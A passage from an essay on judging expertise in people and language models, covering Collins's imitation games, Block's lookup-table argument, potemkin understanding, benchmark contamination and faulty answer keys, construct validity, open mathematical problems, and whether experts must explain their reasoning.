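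One of their proofs shows why failing such a game doesn't necessarily mean incompetence. Suppose every copy of B knows a password and asks for it. A will fail if it has never met a B, even if it can do everything B can. Similarly, a good doctor trained abroad might fail in front of local doctors because she doesn't know their abbreviations.

### When practitioners ask the questions

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use an imitation game in which the judge and the target are both practitioners of some field. The pretender is someone who has spent a long time among practitioners but can't do what they do.

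The game is designed around a distinction between contributory and interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is a command of the field's language good enough to talk as its practitioners do, without being able to do the work. Collins thinks people can acquire interactional expertise through conversation alone, if they have enough of it. In an interview with Anecdote, he calls this the strong interactional hypothesis.

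The first test of the hypothesis used colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colour and so should be able to pass as people who see it normally. Perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison, is rare. Most people without it have heard little talk about it from those who have it, so they should fail when they pretend to have it. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports that, as predicted, judges couldn't distinguish well-immersed pretenders from people with the practical ability by their talk, but could pick out pretenders who lacked the immersion.

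Collins then took the test himself. Since 1972 he had studied the physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, though he was not a physicist. In the mid-2000s he and a real gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions, and other physicists in the field compared the answers. Accounts of the result differ. *faking versus making*, an essay written some twenty years later, says that all but one of the judges took Collins for the physicist. By Collins's account, seven of the nine judges couldn't decide and two thought he was the physicist. His version fits the hypothesis better, because the hypothesis predicts that judges won't be able to tell the two apart, not that they will prefer the pretender.

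In a later, more elaborate test, a Cardiff physicist set eight technical questions, and other sociologists and physicists from other fields also answered them. Collins reports that his marks compared well with those of the gravitational-wave physicists and were markedly better than those of the other groups. He also marked the answers himself, and his marking was closer to the gravitational-wave physicists' than to anyone else's. Decades of conversation in gravitational-wave physics seem to have helped more than being a physicist in another specialty.

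Judges in the game could not ask mathematical questions. According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, Collins and Evans defend this rule by pointing out that physicists aren't doing experiments during the game either. The defence is reasonable if the aim is to test fluency, but a judge who wanted to know whether Collins could do a physicist's job would have started with mathematical questions.

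### Which kind of expertise does the game detect?

The game detects interactional expertise, since Collins and Evans set out to show that people without contributory expertise can pass. Passing is therefore poor evidence that someone can do the work. Failing is better evidence that they can't, because people who do the work usually learn to talk about it. One exception is Croce's chemist, who makes discoveries but can't explain them.

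Collins still had a real skill. He could answer technical questions written by a specialist, and *Experiments with interactional expertise* points out that peer review and scientific committees depend on this kind of competence. In some jobs, it is also hard to separate talk from work. A surgeon who could only talk about surgery would be useless in the operating theatre, but much of the work on a headache consists of asking the right next question and noticing an alarming answer. A chatbot that does this as well as a doctor across many new cases has part of a doctor's contributory expertise, even though it can't examine anyone.

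The essay *faking versus making* suggests that the line between genuine expertise and imitation may not be sharp in science either. It gives the example of a laboratory head who hires staff and chooses projects but has not carried out an experiment for ten years. It also suggests that the distinction may matter less for AI systems in mathematics, where new theorems can be proved from known ones, than in fields where authorities disagree and accepted results are later overturned.

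A more serious limitation is that the judges may be wrong about their own subject. An impostor who passed among phrenologists would give answers as mistaken as theirs. Practitioners can tell whether a candidate sounds like one of them, but finding out whether the practitioners are worth imitating requires checking their track records.

### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could pass Turing's test without any intelligence at all. His argument uses the fact that every conversation of limited length is one of a finite number:

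1. In an hour, two people can type only so many characters, so there are finitely many conversations they could have.
2. Programmers with unlimited time could list every one of these in which the machine's side makes sense.
3. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and it sends the next line.
4. The machine would then give sensible answers to whatever the interrogator typed.
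5. It only looks things up, so it has no more intelligence than a toaster.
6. So the ability to answer sensibly can't be what intelligence consists of.

One reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose an interrogator could say any of a million things at each turn. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages, or about 11 from each side. The table would need 1,000,000¹¹ = 10⁶⁶ entries for the last turn alone, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any real machine that passes must therefore produce many of its answers by a method that needs less storage. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, has used this point to defend the test as evidence of intelligence. Block can accept that, because he was challenging the definition of intelligence, which only requires that the table be conceivable.

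Another reply is that a table built for a one-hour conversation contains no responses for the sixty-first minute, so it lacks the open-ended capacity that people have. But human lives are finite too, and Block could imagine a table long enough to cover a lifetime.

Some critics accept that the table would be intelligent, because its answers would be as good as a person's. Block thinks whatever intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers who wrote the answers. His view seems right for the table, which never works anything out. It is less clearly right for a machine that combines information from people to answer a question none of them had considered.

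The table would be an excellent adviser for a patient if its programmers knew medicine well. It is like Denny, the ski instructor, if he had memorized every possible exam, so Goldman's clause about new questions would never exclude it. Real systems store only part of what people have written and have to produce their other answers some other way. An assessor can try to tell which a system is doing by asking questions that nobody has answered in print.

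### Why physicists ignored a fringe paper

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that language models do badly on such questions because experts leave much of what they know unwritten. Their argument relies on tacit knowledge, which people use but haven't put into words, or can't.

One of their examples is an early type of gas laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down above the top electrode, as that group did. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential, though they didn't need to know why. The explanation became widely known only later. A model trained on the early papers would have had the circuit but not this way of mounting the capacitor.

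Collins also sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor, which claimed that the standard detectors could not work as intended. One of them praised it as professionally done. None of them wanted to study it further, and Collins put together eight reasons:

1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. There was something about the style that they couldn't fully put into words.
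3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by him.
6. He had little record of scientific achievement.
7. The journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of authors and citations.
8. It looked like a typical crank attack on relativity, and physicists had lost interest in those.

The first reason comes from Collins's sociology of science, and the rest came from the physicists. Collins and Thorne consider these judgements almost entirely tacit, and say that physicists learn to make them through conversation in small groups that language models can't join. Even Collins, who had passed as one of these physicists, thinks he lacked the apprenticeship in physics as a whole that such judgements require.

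The list is less tacit than Collins and Thorne suggest. A model with a search engine could find out whether the journal is obscure, what else the author has published and who cites whom, but it might not know how much each fact should count. Collins and Thorne note that a formal limit on self-citation would be hard to set, and wonder whether their own paper, which cites Collins a great deal, would exceed it. They also accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources. But they object that judging by what is common in print would exclude every new idea, whereas physicists know they might be missing "an unknown Einstein" and sometimes consider a strange claim from a respected colleague.

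Most of the reasons on the list are the kind of sign Goldman offers to novices, and none is a specific error in the paper's physics. Experts with too much to read apparently use such signs too, though they have a much better idea of which journals and authors to trust.

### The goat and the car

Collins and Thorne tested their view with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, one of three boxes contains a car and the other two contain goats. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat and offers her a switch to box B. She should accept, because A has a 1/3 chance of containing the car and B now has a 2/3 chance.

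In their version, the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game with the same boxes and offer. In late April 2025 they gave it to 20 AI models, all of which advised switching. Several mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that survivors might prefer the goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. All ten people whose answers the researchers kept did consider this. If the contestant wants a goat, she should stay with box A, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one.

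The comparison between people and models wasn't equal. The researchers first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, which would have made the apocalypse stand out as the part that mattered. They don't report giving the models the same explanation. They also excluded four of the 14 human replies, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. If none of those four people thought of the goat, the human figure falls from 100% to 71%, which is still far above zero. The 20 models were also not all independent, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini.

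The right answer is also open to dispute. In the question, the survivors agree to play the Monty Hall game, in which the car is the prize, and someone in a ruined city might want a car for shelter or parts. Of the ten people, some would stay with A, one would take the visible goat in C, and others said it depended on what the contestant wanted. A good answer would probably cover both a contestant who wants the car and one who wants a goat. So the models' answers were at fault more for missing that the prize might have changed than for the advice they gave.

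Collins and Thorne describe a similar failure that they call overshadowing, in which the usual version of a problem is so common in print that a model misses a change to it. When GPT-4o was told that a dead cat had gone into a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked for the probability that the cat would be alive a day later, it answered 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment. The same thing may have happened with the goats. If so, the models might have had the information that a goat is useful after an apocalypse but failed to use it. Asking them directly which prize a survivor would prefer would have helped to settle this.

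All 20 models date from the spring of 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a retest on current models. A retest with the same puzzle would be hard to interpret, because the paper may be in newer models' training data.

### What would count against Collins and Thorne?

Collins and Thorne expected models to solve their puzzle within a year or two of publication, but they don't think this would show that the models had become better at reasoning. In their view, models often seem to get cleverer because people have written more about a problem, or because developers have corrected the answer by hand. Their example is a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors are glass, so the contestant can see the car. ChatGPT failed it in 2023 and later got it right, presumably after people had discussed it online.

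If later success and continued failure both fit the claim, this puzzle can't test it. Collins and Thorne accept that changes in design and training can improve models, and say they are describing only one class of apparent improvements. But they also write that models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question, which can be tested. An assessor could write a few hundred puzzles in which a small circumstance changes the answer, keep them unpublished, and give each new generation of models a fresh batch. If Collins and Thorne are right, models should keep failing the fresh puzzles while improving on published ones. Steadily rising scores on the fresh puzzles would be strong evidence against their claim, particularly if the models had learned from the same text and differed only in later training or time to reason.

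Some evidence already points that way. Collins tried his own version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the doors were opaque but the goats had defecated on their way to the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Models that reason step by step have also improved at decoding unlikely messages in a simple cipher, though nobody had published those messages. Reports that AI systems have solved open mathematical problems are even harder to explain by what people had already written about those problems. Collins and Thorne would probably reply that some sciences have such settled rules that machines can contribute to them. That may be true, but it would limit their claim to less settled fields.

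They have also begun a test that could support their view. In April 2025 they asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them said no. They plan to ask again as a new research programme, announced by the US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., adds to the writing about autism. Good new evidence should change the models' answers, just as it should change a doctor's mind. But if the models changed their answers because of many weak studies that specialists dismissed, they would seem to lack the judgement that the physicists used to set aside the fringe paper.

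## Do tests made for people work on AI systems?

A medical licensing exam covers only a small part of medicine, yet a student who passes can usually answer many questions that weren't on it. Developers give the same kinds of exam to language models, and often conclude from a pass that the model can also answer many questions that weren't on the exam. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) identifies what must be true of a test-taker for that conclusion to follow.

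### Why a short exam works on people

People misunderstand most things in only a few ways, and examiners know many of them. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one haiku is enough to reveal the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. Let X contain every string of text that bears on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each item in X the value 1 if the item is valid and 0 if it isn't. There is one correct interpretation, f*, and a set Fₕ of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of items such that

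if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who gets every item in the keystone set right must therefore have understood the concept.

Leap years are a small example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. Suppose people make only two mistakes, either forgetting the exception or thinking that no year ending in 00 is a leap year. A machine might instead have no rule and classify as leap years only those that its training text often calls leap years.

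| Is it a leap year? | 1900 | 2000 | 2024 | 2096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Person who forgets the exception | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Person who excludes every year ending in 00 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Machine that goes by familiar years | no | yes | yes | no |

For people, 1900 and 2000 form a keystone set because anyone who makes either of the two mistakes will get one of these years wrong. The machine also gets both years right, since explanations of the rule often use them as examples, but it is wrong about 2096. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages of legend, which were only façades. The machine's interpretation agrees with the correct one, f*, on every item in the keystone set S but differs from it elsewhere. Each item the machine gets wrong, such as 2096, is a potemkin.

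They conclude that a keystone set made for people is a valid test of machines if machines can hold only the interpretations that people can. The test would also work if a machine could misunderstand leap years in its own way, as long as every wrong interpretation it could hold made it get at least one question wrong. An examiner who knew about this machine's habit could add 2096 to the exam. But examiners have had centuries to learn what mistakes students make, and only a few years to learn what mistakes language models make.

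An AI system that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another random sample from the same exam. But it may not be able to do the other things that a person with the same mark could do, such as advise a patient.

### Defining a concept and using it

The researchers used definitions as their keystones, assuming that someone who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. Seven language models, all released by early 2025, defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct.

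The models then had to use the same concepts by deciding whether an example fitted, writing an example under constraints, or editing an example so that it did or didn't fit. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and psychologists labelled the biases in Reddit posts. The table shows how often models misapplied concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | All models | Best model | Worst model |
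|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Write an example | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

Guessing whether an example fits would give a failure rate of 50%. The paper doubles its failure rates for that task so that guessing counts as 1, and reports 0.55 where the table has 28%. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticizes the doubling for making the failures look bigger. That seems fair, but the post then halves the figures for all three tasks, so its 20% figure for writing and editing is too low.

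In one strange failure, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. To see how common such contradictions were, the researchers had models write an example or non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and o3-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, did so in under 2%.

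In another experiment, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and then marked the answers. Its marks were wrong or inconsistent 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because it misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then marks it right. But it also counts every slip as a misunderstanding, including slips that a tired expert might make. In their example, Claude correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then fails to agree with its own answer.

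The LessWrong post's main objection is that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The researchers give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the tasks to people. Someone who can define an anapest (two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one) might struggle to write one about friendship that includes the word "gravity". So the study doesn't establish that only machines have this gap between defining a concept and using it, though it does show that a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that the model could use the concept.

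The researchers anticipated part of this objection and extended the keystone to include several correct classifications as well as the definition. They found only modest gains. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten further questions correctly. A student who is right 90% of the time would get ten in a row right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Their broader claim that potemkins invalidate existing benchmarks also seems too strong, since many exams ask candidates to apply concepts as well as define them.

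Nobody seems to have repeated the study on models from 2026. Related work suggests that the gap has narrowed for some tasks but hasn't closed:

- In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), GPT-5.2 caught about 96% of falsified definitions, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Without it, the model sometimes reached the right verdict by a faulty argument.
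- *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that leading models classify types of game very accurately.
- *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found that models can answer direct questions about a character's state of mind better than questions that require them to apply the answer. The gap varied a lot between models and tests, and better prompts or further training recovered part of it.

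A gap between what a model says and what it does can also be hard to interpret. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ, so the equilibrium is for each to choose at random with certain probabilities. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) describes 20 replies in which Claude Haiku 5.5 played one side of such a game. It stated its own probability correctly in 17 of them, but then picked its move on other grounds, such as the players' joint earnings. This may not be a failure to apply what it knew, because at the equilibrium both moves have the same expected payoff, so no single choice is a mistake. Only a long series of choices could show whether the model was randomising.

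Asking for several applications of the same rule is more informative than asking for one. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) gave models puzzles that required inferring a rule from examples and applying it to ten new cases. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one case right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Its overall accuracy was a little under two thirds. If it had been equally likely to get every case right, it would have gotten all ten right in fewer than 2% of the puzzles, so it probably understood some rules well and others only partly. An average score doesn't show that difference, and neither does a test with one question per rule.

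### Contamination, bad answer keys and shortcuts

A score can mislead for more ordinary reasons, such as contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in the system's training data. The system is then like Denny, the ski instructor who memorised the physiology exam. Suppose a system has memorised the answers to 40 of an exam's 100 questions and can solve 60% of the others. It will score 76, although it would get about 60 on 100 new questions.

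Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. A model may have memorised part of an answer, or something closely related to it. Developers also tend to keep methods that raise the score on a popular benchmark, so over time their methods come to fit that benchmark. Models did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, than on the originals, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason.

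Faulty answer keys usually make a system look worse than it is. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, with automatic tests that accept or reject a system's code. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

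These faults are worse together. A system that solves one of the 82 problems correctly in its own way may fail, while one that remembers the original solution will pass. Among the top-ranked systems, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports similar problems. On one benchmark in condensed-matter theory, experts attributed 30 of 32 errors to the benchmark and 2 to the model. After the audit, one model's average score rose from 61.5% to 84.2%. But audits that focus on failed questions can make a system look too good, because nobody checks for wrong answers that were marked correct.

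A shortcut is a way of getting the right answers on a test without using the ability the test is meant to measure. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Berlin who answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did well only if he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Questioners unconsciously moved their heads slightly when he reached the right number, and he stopped tapping when he saw this. His owner had spent years teaching him and sincerely believed that he could count.

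Contamination and shortcuts need different checks. New questions expose a system that has memorised the old ones, but Hans would have answered new sums correctly as long as the questioner knew the answers. Pfungst exposed the shortcut by varying whether the questioner knew the answer, which shouldn't matter to a horse that can count.

In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a program that seemed to recognise horses in photographs. Many of the horse pictures in its training set had the same source tag in a corner, and the program relied on it. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a car, the program classified the car as a horse. Testing the program on new photographs from the same source would not have revealed the problem.

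Language models can apply a familiar argument just because a problem resembles a standard one. In the physics audit, a model made four attempts at a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight. Each time, it applied a standard centre-of-mass argument to the fragments' landing points, where it doesn't hold. A physics student could easily make the same mistake. An assessor needs to know whether the model also goes wrong on other problems that resemble a standard one but have a different answer.

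### Does the test measure what it claims to?

A benchmark with new questions and a perfect answer key may still not measure what its makers say it does. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. A chatbot's score on picking the right diagnosis from a list shows how well it does that task, but calling the score a measure of clinical reasoning requires separate evidence.

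Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors concluded. They found weaknesses in nearly every one:

- 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of these definitions were open to dispute.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
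- 38% took material from human exams or other existing sources.
- 32% compared the models with people.
- 16% used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty.
- 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Reusing human exams can cause subtle problems. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Good results on it are therefore little evidence of how well a model would handle larger numbers.

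The review is based mainly on what authors reported, so it can't show how many benchmarks mislead. A benchmark with no stated definition might still measure its subject quite well. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies publish themselves. But its figure for uncertainty is worrying however good the questions are, because without an estimate of uncertainty, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

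One way to check construct validity is to compare benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that several tests of mathematical reasoning should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and that the pattern of scores should also separate this ability from others (discriminant validity). The simplest version treats the score of model i on benchmark j as

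xᵢⱼ = λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ,

where θᵢ is the model's underlying ability, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark reflects it, and εᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the score. If the maths tests agreed with each other no better than with tests of French history, they would probably be measuring general ability and not mathematics in particular. Agreement isn't proof either. Two tests could agree because both had leaked into the same models' training data.

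### Rewording the question

A natural remedy is to change a problem so that a memorised answer or shortcut no longer works. Collins and Thorne's puzzle about the goat and the car was a test of this kind. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) recounts an earlier dispute that shows how hard the results can be to interpret.

In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or beat the average person on new problems of analogy. One kind of problem used strings of letters. If ABC becomes ABE, for example, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves two places forward. Lewis and Mitchell then gave models the same kind of problem with a reordered alphabet. The models did much worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

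Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problem also required counting. A model that has learned the usual alphabet well can find the letter two places after O without counting. In a scrambled alphabet it has to count, and the models of the time did that badly unless they could run code. People have to keep track of places too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

The dispute is about whether counting is part of the ability or only something this test happens to need. It seems better to treat it as separate, because someone who is bad at counting may still see the analogy. The reply also predicts that models should do well on the scrambled alphabet once they have help with counting. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmarks in general measure the extra skills separately, so that one can tell which of them caused a failure.

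Some newer models still make mistakes on altered problems. *CORE* (2025) describes how GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly restated a theorem about which fractions can solve a polynomial equation, but misjudged a problem that swapped the numerator and denominator. *A2RBench* (2026) tests more recent models on abstract reasoning tasks, and in some tasks it replaces familiar symbols with others to see how far accuracy falls. On 108 of its tasks, GPT-5 scored 38%, while the later GPT-5.2 scored 18%. GPT-5 also used about 3,200 word fragments per task, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-5.2, so part of the difference in scores may reflect how long each model worked rather than its ability.

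*Line Goes Up?* (2025) takes results from deliberately awkward test items as strong evidence that language models lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. This may be right for the models tested, but models that reason step by step now do much better on some altered problems, such as the cipher with unlikely messages, so old failures are weak evidence about current systems. Altered problems also stop working as tests once they are in newer models' training data.

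### Questions written after training

The simplest way to avoid contamination is to write new questions and keep them secret. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back part of every benchmark and adding a canary string, a unique line of text that helps developers spot test files in their training data. A program can also generate new questions by changing the numbers in a sum or the layout of a maze.

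Both methods have limits. A new question may closely resemble an old one, and a program that varies only the numbers will never reveal that a system relies on the wording. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the answer key, which is a problem because the audits found so many errors. New questions don't help if the system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

### Problems that nobody has solved

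An open problem has no published answer to memorise. In September 2026 Epoch AI released the FrontierMath Erdős set, 68 open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them in a run with a fixed budget.

If the proofs are correct, the system can't have copied them from an answer key or learned them from a published discussion of the solution. Block's lookup table also fails here, unless its programmers had solved the problems themselves. A correct proof also can't depend on luck the way a multiple-choice answer can, because every step has to hold. So a success like this is much better evidence of mathematical ability than another high exam mark.

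Testing a model on open problems doesn't fully rule out that it is repeating a known solution. A problem counts as open when the people who keep the list know of no solution, but they may have missed a published one. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing them, replied that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Finding published solutions is useful, but it is a different skill from solving open problems.

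In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) gives several reasons to doubt claims that language models have made discoveries. Outsiders can't search the training data, so they can't confirm that a result is new. Companies keep changing their models, which makes results hard to repeat. They often don't publish the conversations that led to a discovery, so nobody can tell how much a human expert contributed. They also tend not to report failed attempts. If a company tries a thousand problems and announces three successes, readers may think its model is much better than it is.

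A fixed set of problems deals with the last of these complaints, because the 66 failures are part of the result. A fixed budget also makes systems easier to compare. Mossel goes further and argues that claims that language models have produced new science can't be refuted, and so aren't rigorous scientific claims. This seems too strong for a claim about a particular theorem, which a critic can refute by finding a gap in the proof or an earlier paper with the same result. His argument is stronger against the claim that a system reasons as well as a scientist, since it is less clear what would count against that.

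Failing to solve one of these problems is almost no evidence against a person's expertise, because no mathematician is known to have solved any of them before. The same should hold for a machine, so a score of 3% doesn't mean what it would on an ordinary exam, where it would suggest that the candidate knew nothing. Solving two of the problems doesn't show how hard those two were, because many good mathematicians have failed to solve some open problems, while other problems have attracted little attention. The result also doesn't show whether the same system would ask a patient about a blood thinner.

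### When a machine fails unfairly

An assessor can also underrate a system by failing it for reasons she would excuse in a person. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises the psychologist Chaz Firestone's three conditions for a fair comparison. Researchers should give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, and adapt the task to whichever is doing it.

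Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failed test always shows a missing ability. They cite a study in which people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. Collins and Thorne's comparison had a similar flaw, because only the people heard an explanation of the original puzzle.

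Some tasks are trivial for people but not for language models. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tests whether leading models can copy a string of 1,000 letters, all of them a or b. A patient person could do this without special ability. If an exam required such copying, a model might fail it for a reason unrelated to the subject.

A model can also fail a test because the answer is too long to write out. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed on harder versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, or 16,383 moves for 14 disks. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* quotes a critic who said that every model would score zero beyond 13 disks because it couldn't write out that many moves. If he is right, those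 failures don't show that the models couldn't find the solution. But length wouldn't explain a failure with 8 disks, which take 255 moves. An assessor could avoid the problem by asking for a short program that prints the moves.

The amount of computation a model can do before answering also affects whether it answers correctly. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can take more or fewer internal steps before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, where the writer "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With few steps the model preferred "jars", and with more steps it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".

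A system may have both a sound method and memorised answers. In experiments, a small model trained on clock arithmetic learned a general method, but its memorised answers still interfered with its results on new sums. Its performance improved once those answers had faded. Something similar might be why GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and recognise a bad rhyme but still wrote a bad one itself, although nobody has shown this.

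Millière and Rathkopf's other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a method must lack generality if people don't use it. Suppose a model adds numbers by an unfamiliar procedure. If the procedure works for any two numbers, the model can add, unlike one that looks up every sum in a giant table and can't work out a sum that is missing. This distinction seems right, and it fits the truth-linked definition of expertise.

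Critics sometimes hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and language models showed similar inconsistencies in everyday reasoning about cause and effect. In 15 of 22 kinds of question, a small model's answers matched individual people's answers about as closely as people's answers matched each other's. An assessor who took such mistakes as proof that the model couldn't reason would have to conclude the same about the people. The study also gives some reason to think machines' misunderstandings aren't always as different from people's as the argument about potemkins suggests. But agreement on everyday questions doesn't show that machines misunderstand medical exam questions in the ways students do.

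Anyone can defend a favourite system by blaming each failure on the test, so these explanations need testing too. If counting or a lack of practice caused the failure, removing that obstacle should raise the score, as it did when Lampinen gave the models worked examples. If the score stays low, the explanation was probably wrong. Some explanations matter only to researchers. If a chatbot misses a bleed and sends the patient home, it doesn't help the patient that the chatbot could have recognised the bleed with more time to reason.

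## Must an expert be able to explain what it does?

In the *Gorgias*, Socrates refuses to call anything a craft unless its practitioner can explain why it works. Examiners make a similar demand when they ask candidates to show their working. This test would be convenient for AI systems, since a language model will produce an explanation of almost anything on request.

### Why Plato wanted an account

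Plato gives his best-known reason for requiring experts to explain what they do in the *Meno*. Socrates points out that a guide who has never travelled the road to Larissa, but has a correct opinion about it, will lead people there as well as a guide who knows the way. Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than correct opinion. Socrates compares correct opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works ran away unless tied down. Correct opinions are useful while they stay, but they tend to escape. People tie them down, and turn them into knowledge, by working out why they are true.

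Suppose a nurse believes that patients on blood thinners need a scan after a blow to the head, but only because a colleague told her. If a confident doctor says the scan is unnecessary, she has no answer and may give up a correct belief. A nurse who knows that these drugs slow clotting, so a small bleed can keep growing, is harder to talk out of it. She can also apply the rule to a new drug with the same effect, and she will see that it doesn't cover a patient who stopped taking the drug a year ago.

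An explanation also lets other people correct an expert before anything goes wrong. If the nurse gives her reason, a pharmacist can tell her that a particular drug doesn't affect clotting. Without her reason, her colleagues have to wait for the scans to check her conclusion.

This argument shows that an account is useful, but not that every expert has one. Reasoning can also make people hold on to a false opinion, as it did with the phrenologists.

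### Skilled people who can't say how they do it

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) gives the examples of a craftsman who just knows where to strike the chisel and a clinician who diagnoses better than she can explain.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules, while experts have seen so many cases that they recognise what to do. An expert who has to state rules will tend to recite the ones she learned as a student and no longer uses. If they are right, an examiner who insists on hearing rules may rate a student above an expert.

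Some experts can explain more of what they do when asked the right questions. The neonatal nurses who spotted infections before blood tests could detect them were able to describe many of the signs once researchers took them through particular cases. An assessor who asks only for general rules may therefore underestimate what an expert can explain.

People can also sincerely give a sensible but false explanation for a choice. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. They weren't experts in what they were judging, so the experiment doesn't show how often experts make this mistake.

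### Three demands that are easy to confuse

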